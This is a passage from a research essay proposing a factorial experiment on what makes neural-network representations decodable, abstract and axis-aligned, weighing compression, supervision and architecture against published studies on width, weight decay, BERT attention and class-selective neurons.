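These factors give 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations. Training each with 20 random seeds, the number that Alleman and colleagues used, takes 960 runs. Shuffled labels add 320 runs, 20 for each of the 16 combinations of the other four factors. The untrained networks need no extra runs, because the experimenter can save each network before training. If a run takes one minute, all 1,280 take about 21 hours on a single processor.

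The experiment should use Adam rather than plain gradient descent. With plain gradient descent and initial weights that favour no direction, a one-hidden-layer network with rotated activation axes trains in the same way as an ordinary network, except that its hidden activity is expressed in rotated coordinates. Any alignment then has to follow the activation axes, so we know the result in advance. Adam favours the neurons' own axes, so with Adam we can test whether alignment follows the activation function or the optimiser.

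Each sense of "readable" needs its own measure:

- **Decodable:** the accuracy of a linear probe for shape on new samples, compared with the same probe on the inputs, on the untrained network and on random labels.
- **Abstract:** the abstraction score, and the accuracy on blue items of a probe fitted on red ones.
- **Axis-aligned:** the share of each neuron's variance across the four mean responses that comes from its strongest component (shape, colour or their interaction), averaged over neurons.
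- **Causally used:** the rise in output error after deleting the shape direction, compared with deleting a random direction of equal variance.

The measure of axis alignment has a high baseline. If a layer represents only shape and colour, with equal strength, randomly rotating its activity gives an average score of (1 + 2/π)/2, or about 0.82. A score of 0.85 would therefore be very weak evidence of alignment.

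The last measure is necessary because networks can represent a variable that hardly affects their decisions. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) gives an example from AlexNet, an image classifier whose decisions depend more on texture than on shape. Linear probes on its convolutional layers nevertheless identified shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with 65.6%.

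### Two invented results

A factor's main effect is the average difference between its levels. An interaction is a difference between differences, such as the effect of weight decay with one set of targets minus its effect with another. A large main effect of weight decay or width on abstraction would support compression, as would a higher score after adding the weighted sums. A large effect of the targets that hardly varied with width, weight decay or activation function would support supervision. A difference between tanh and ReLU would support architecture, as would alignment that moves with the activation axes.

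The numbers in the next table are invented. They are average abstraction scores for shape in two imaginary outcomes of the experiment.

| Targets | Weight decay | Outcome A (invented) | Outcome B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour | None | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Shape and colour | Moderate | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Exclusive-or alone | None | −0.80 | −0.80 |
| Exclusive-or alone | Moderate | −0.85 | −0.85 |

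Outcome A would separate the accounts. With shape and colour as targets, weight decay raises the score by 0.60, and supervision alone can't explain this because the labels are the same with and without weight decay. Each score is an average over 160 runs, so if scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of this difference is only about 0.01. With exclusive-or labels, weight decay lowers the score by 0.05. The main effect of weight decay, averaged over the two sets of targets, is 0.275, which is far from the effect in either case. The interaction, which is the difference between the two effects, is 0.65. It is more informative because it means that weight decay produces abstraction only when the targets contain separate variables.

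Outcome B doesn't separate supervision from compression, because both accounts predict that the targets affect the score, which they change by about 1.7. Weight decay hardly changes the score, which counts against an explicit penalty as the cause. But gradient descent's bias toward simple solutions is present in every row, so comparing the rows can't show whether that bias is the cause.

The theory does not show which outcome to expect, because the proof by Wang and colleagues requires a penalty on both layers, but the linear model of Yang and colleagues does not.

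If outcome B occurred, a further test could start with a trained network that performs the task well and add hidden neurons that respond to the interaction of shape and colour, with output weights of zero. This would lower the abstraction score without changing the outputs. Training would then continue, with and without weight decay. Without decay, the new neurons' input weights would have no gradient at first, and they would never change if the outputs were already perfect. With decay, those weights would shrink and abstraction would return. The result is harder to predict in networks that still make errors on noisy inputs. If abstraction returned in those networks without decay, that would be evidence that training itself favours it.

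### Matching the loss does not match the representation

The added neurons also illustrate a general problem with comparing networks that perform equally well, which is that their internal representations can be very different. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) describe every way a linear network with one hidden layer can reach the lowest possible squared error. They could even arrange the hidden layer's representations of a set of items in the shape of an elephant without changing the network's outputs.

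Suppose the four inputs are orthogonal vectors of length 1. One hidden neuron equals the shape variable, another equals the colour variable, and the outputs copy them. The abstraction score is 1. Adding a third neuron that equals k times the interaction, and that the outputs ignore, changes the score to (1 − k²)/(1 + k²), which is 0 when k = 1 and −0.6 when k = 2. The error stays at zero, but the sum of squared weights rises from 10 to 14 and then to 26, so the first network is preferable only under a measure that includes the weights.

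Braun and colleagues show that neither low error on new data nor robustness to noisy inputs forces the hidden layer to reflect the structure of the task. But choosing the solution with the smallest weights, or requiring robustness to noise in the weights, determines how similar the representations are to one another. This makes the compression account of abstraction more plausible. However, gradient descent may not reach these solutions, and the result does not explain axis alignment.

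### Other hidden differences

Abstraction may rise close to 1 and then fall during training, so which network scores higher can depend on when training stops. Weight decay also changes how fast a network learns. The experimenter should therefore record the abstraction score throughout training and compare networks at the same loss, after the same number of steps and at the end of training. If weight decay keeps some networks from reaching a very low loss, the loss used for the comparison must be one that all of them reach.

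Widening a network can also change how it learns. With common ways of setting the initial weights, each weight in a wider network needs to move less to correct the outputs. In the limit of large width, the hidden layer barely changes and only the readout adapts. Researchers call this lazy learning, and they call it rich learning when the hidden features change substantially. *From lazy to rich to exclusive task representations in neural networks* (Farrell, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) reviews an experiment in which networks classified pictures of trees by leafiness in one context and by branchiness in another. Networks that started with small weights discarded the irrelevant property more strongly than those that started with large ones. A drop in abstraction after widening could therefore occur because the features changed less during training, rather than because neurons were less scarce.

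Maximal update parameterisation (μP) avoids this by adjusting the initial weights and learning rates to the network's width, so that features keep changing even in very wide networks. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, explains that if wide networks are to train effectively, only one degree of freedom remains in these choices, and it controls how rich the learning is. The factorial experiment should use μP and report how far the hidden layer moved from its starting point. Repeating the experiment with a second initial scale would double the number of runs to 2,560.

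*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) trained networks of many widths under μP. Beyond a certain width, the networks had nearly the same loss, predictions and hidden-layer similarities between inputs. That width was about 128 channels per layer for networks trained on 5 million small images, and about 4,000 for transformers trained on Wikipedia text. The abstraction score depends only on the similarities between inputs, so networks with the same similarities must have the same score. The finding is therefore indirect evidence that a shortage of neurons does not cause abstraction in networks this wide. However, networks of different widths became less alike late in training on harder tasks, and when they were trained repeatedly on the same data.

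*The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength* (2024) also found that networks of different widths agreed more closely when learning was richer. The narrow networks in the factorial experiment must therefore be small enough to make neurons scarce, and 64 neurons may be too many for two variables. A pilot run could try 2, 4 and 8 neurons.

Layer width also affects the measurements. A linear probe on 1,024 neurons has 16 times as many weights as one on 64 and can usually fit any labelling of 1,000 training examples. To control for this, the experimenter can reduce every layer to the same number of principal components before probing, or tune the probe's regularization penalty separately for each layer.

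Noise in the averages also lowers the abstraction score. Suppose a representation is perfectly abstract, with a shape direction of length 1, and the total variance within each of the four groups is 10. With 20 samples per group, the noise in each estimated shape direction has an expected squared length of 2 × 10/20 = 1, the same as the true direction, so the measured score would be about 0.5. With 1,000 samples per group, it would be about 0.98.

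### Structure and performance during training

Tests during training can show whether a readable structure helps a network learn. If the network can perform a task before the structure appears, it did not need the structure to learn the task. If the structure appears first, it may have helped, and the experimenter can check by penalising the structure during training.

*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) studies BERT, a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. Some of BERT's attention heads come to focus on grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In all three training runs, this pattern appeared abruptly during a steep fall in the loss between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. Shortly afterwards, the model more reliably preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones.

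The researchers then added a term to the loss that penalised attention between grammatically related words. After 100,000 steps, accuracy on the grammar test was 67%, compared with 74% after ordinary training. Rewarding such attention throughout training left grammar accuracy at 74% but raised the loss from 1.77 to 2.39. Penalising it for only the first 3,000 steps gave a loss of 1.75, slightly better than ordinary training, though this advantage faded in longer runs. Attention between related words therefore helped with grammar, but increasing it did not make the network a better language model.

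The penalty is an imperfect test of readability because it discourages the model from attending to the words that carry grammatical information. The model's grammar might therefore suffer because it had less access to this information, rather than because it lost a readable format. A fairer test would penalise the format while leaving the information available.

The timing gives mixed evidence about compression. The complexity of the model's activity, measured by how many dimensions it varied along, fell steeply just before the structure appeared, as expected if compression produced the structure. But complexity rose again after the structure appeared and before grammar improved.

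### Class-selective neurons

A readable structure can also outlast its usefulness. Image classifiers often contain neurons that respond much more to one category than to others, even in early layers. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this with the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a neuron's average activity for its favourite category and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

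Leavitt and Morcos added the average selectivity index to the loss, so that training would reduce or increase selectivity, and ran 20 seeds for each setting. In one network trained on small photographs, they reduced selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without affecting test accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 while lowering accuracy by about 2 percentage points. In another network, reducing selectivity improved accuracy by over 2 points. Increasing selectivity made every network perform worse. Training might have lowered the index merely by rotating the selective directions away from single neurons, so they also searched for the most selective combinations of neurons and found that selectivity had fallen there too.

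In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) examined why networks learn class-selective neurons that they may not need. They followed ResNet-50 through 90 epochs of training on ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell within a few epochs in the early and middle layers, though it never disappeared completely, and stayed high in the last layers. Switching off the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more damage in the first epochs than later, but switching off random neurons did even more damage throughout training.

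Ranadive and colleagues then applied a strong penalty on selectivity to the early and middle layers. Applying the penalty from the start lowered accuracy throughout training, but introducing it after one or five epochs hardly affected accuracy. They conclude that the selective neurons in the trained network are left over from a brief period when they were useful. They suggest that the network is nearly linear during this period, and that the later layers use crude category signals from the earlier ones.

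An experimenter who examined only the finished network would find these neurons readable and might look for their function there. An explanation based on what the finished network needs would have the same problem, whether it appealed to compression, supervision or architecture.

The evidence that selectivity is necessary in the first epoch is weaker. A weak penalty on selectivity from the start made little difference, and strongly encouraging selectivity in the first epochs also harmed training, so any strong extra term in the loss may disrupt a network that has just started to learn. A useful control would penalise an unrelated property equally strongly over the same epoch. When Ranadive and colleagues removed the penalty after the first few epochs, the networks recovered over more than 20 epochs.

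The shape-and-colour experiment could include a similar penalty on the abstraction score. But training could easily lower the score without affecting the task, by creating interaction neurons that the outputs ignore, so the experimenter would have to remove unused activity before measuring whether the penalty had worked.

### Small language models

The proposed design could extend to language models of about 10 million weights. The training text would mix simple stories with sentences about 400 invented nouns, 100 for each combination of shape and colour. Each noun would be a single token, so its spelling would give no clue to the object's properties. In one version of the text, separate sentences would state each object's colour and shape. In another, they would state only a made-up property determined by the exclusive-or of the two. Further sentences that depend on shape or colour alone,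 such as those about which objects roll, would replace the weighted sums. The experimenter would measure the model's activity at the noun, before the text mentions any property.

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token. For 10 million weights and a billion tokens, that is 6 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 1 hour 40 minutes on a graphics processor that sustains 10¹³ operations per second. Training all 48 combinations with five seeds each would take 240 runs and about 400 processor-hours, or $800 at an assumed price of $2 an hour. For a model like the BERT that Chen and colleagues trained, with about 110 million weights and 13 billion tokens in 100,000 steps, the same 240 runs would take about 5,800 hours on a processor ten times as fast, and cost about $11,500 at the same hourly price. Repeating the experiment on frontier models would be far too expensive, but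 researchers could use the small experiments to predict how a few larger models will differ, and then test the predictions.

### What published experiments have already covered

*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) covers several predictions in the table. Hermann and Lampinen trained two image classifiers on pictures that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. Linear probes could decode all three properties from untrained networks, with colour the easiest and texture the hardest. Training on one property made it easier to decode, unless decoding accuracy was already at the maximum, and made the other two harder to decode, though they stayed above chance. This supports supervision as an explanation of decodability, but it also fits a compression account in which training removes information the task does not need.

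They also trained networks on pictures in which two properties both predicted the label perfectly, so supervision alone gave no reason to prefer either. The networks still represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture, which was also the order in the untrained networks. In some layers, the less well represented property even became harder to decode than before training. The targets therefore did not determine which property the networks represented best. The remaining possible explanations are the structure of the images, the architecture and a preference for easy solutions.

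| Study | What it varied | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Alleman and colleagues | Activation function, separability of the labels, input noise | Decodability, abstraction |
| Yang and colleagues | Initial weights, depth | Abstraction |
| Johnston and Fusi | Number and kind of tasks, width, depth | Transfer of decoders to unfamiliar objects |
| Vyas and colleagues | Width under μP | Similarities between inputs |
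| Hermann and Lampinen | Targets, training or none | Decodability |
| Bird | Activation axes | Axis alignment |

Alleman and colleagues come closest to the proposed design, since they crossed three factors. They also tested a ReLU capped at 1, which would be a useful extra level for the activation function. It gave almost the same results as tanh, which suggests that tanh's flat regions at both ends matter more than its symmetry around zero. The contrast between tanh and ReLU also appeared in convolutional networks trained on photographs. But in the exclusive-or task, they measured abstraction only for the trained label and not for the two variables behind it, so they only partly fill that cell. No row includes targets crossed with weight decay, the combination that would distinguish outcomes A and B.
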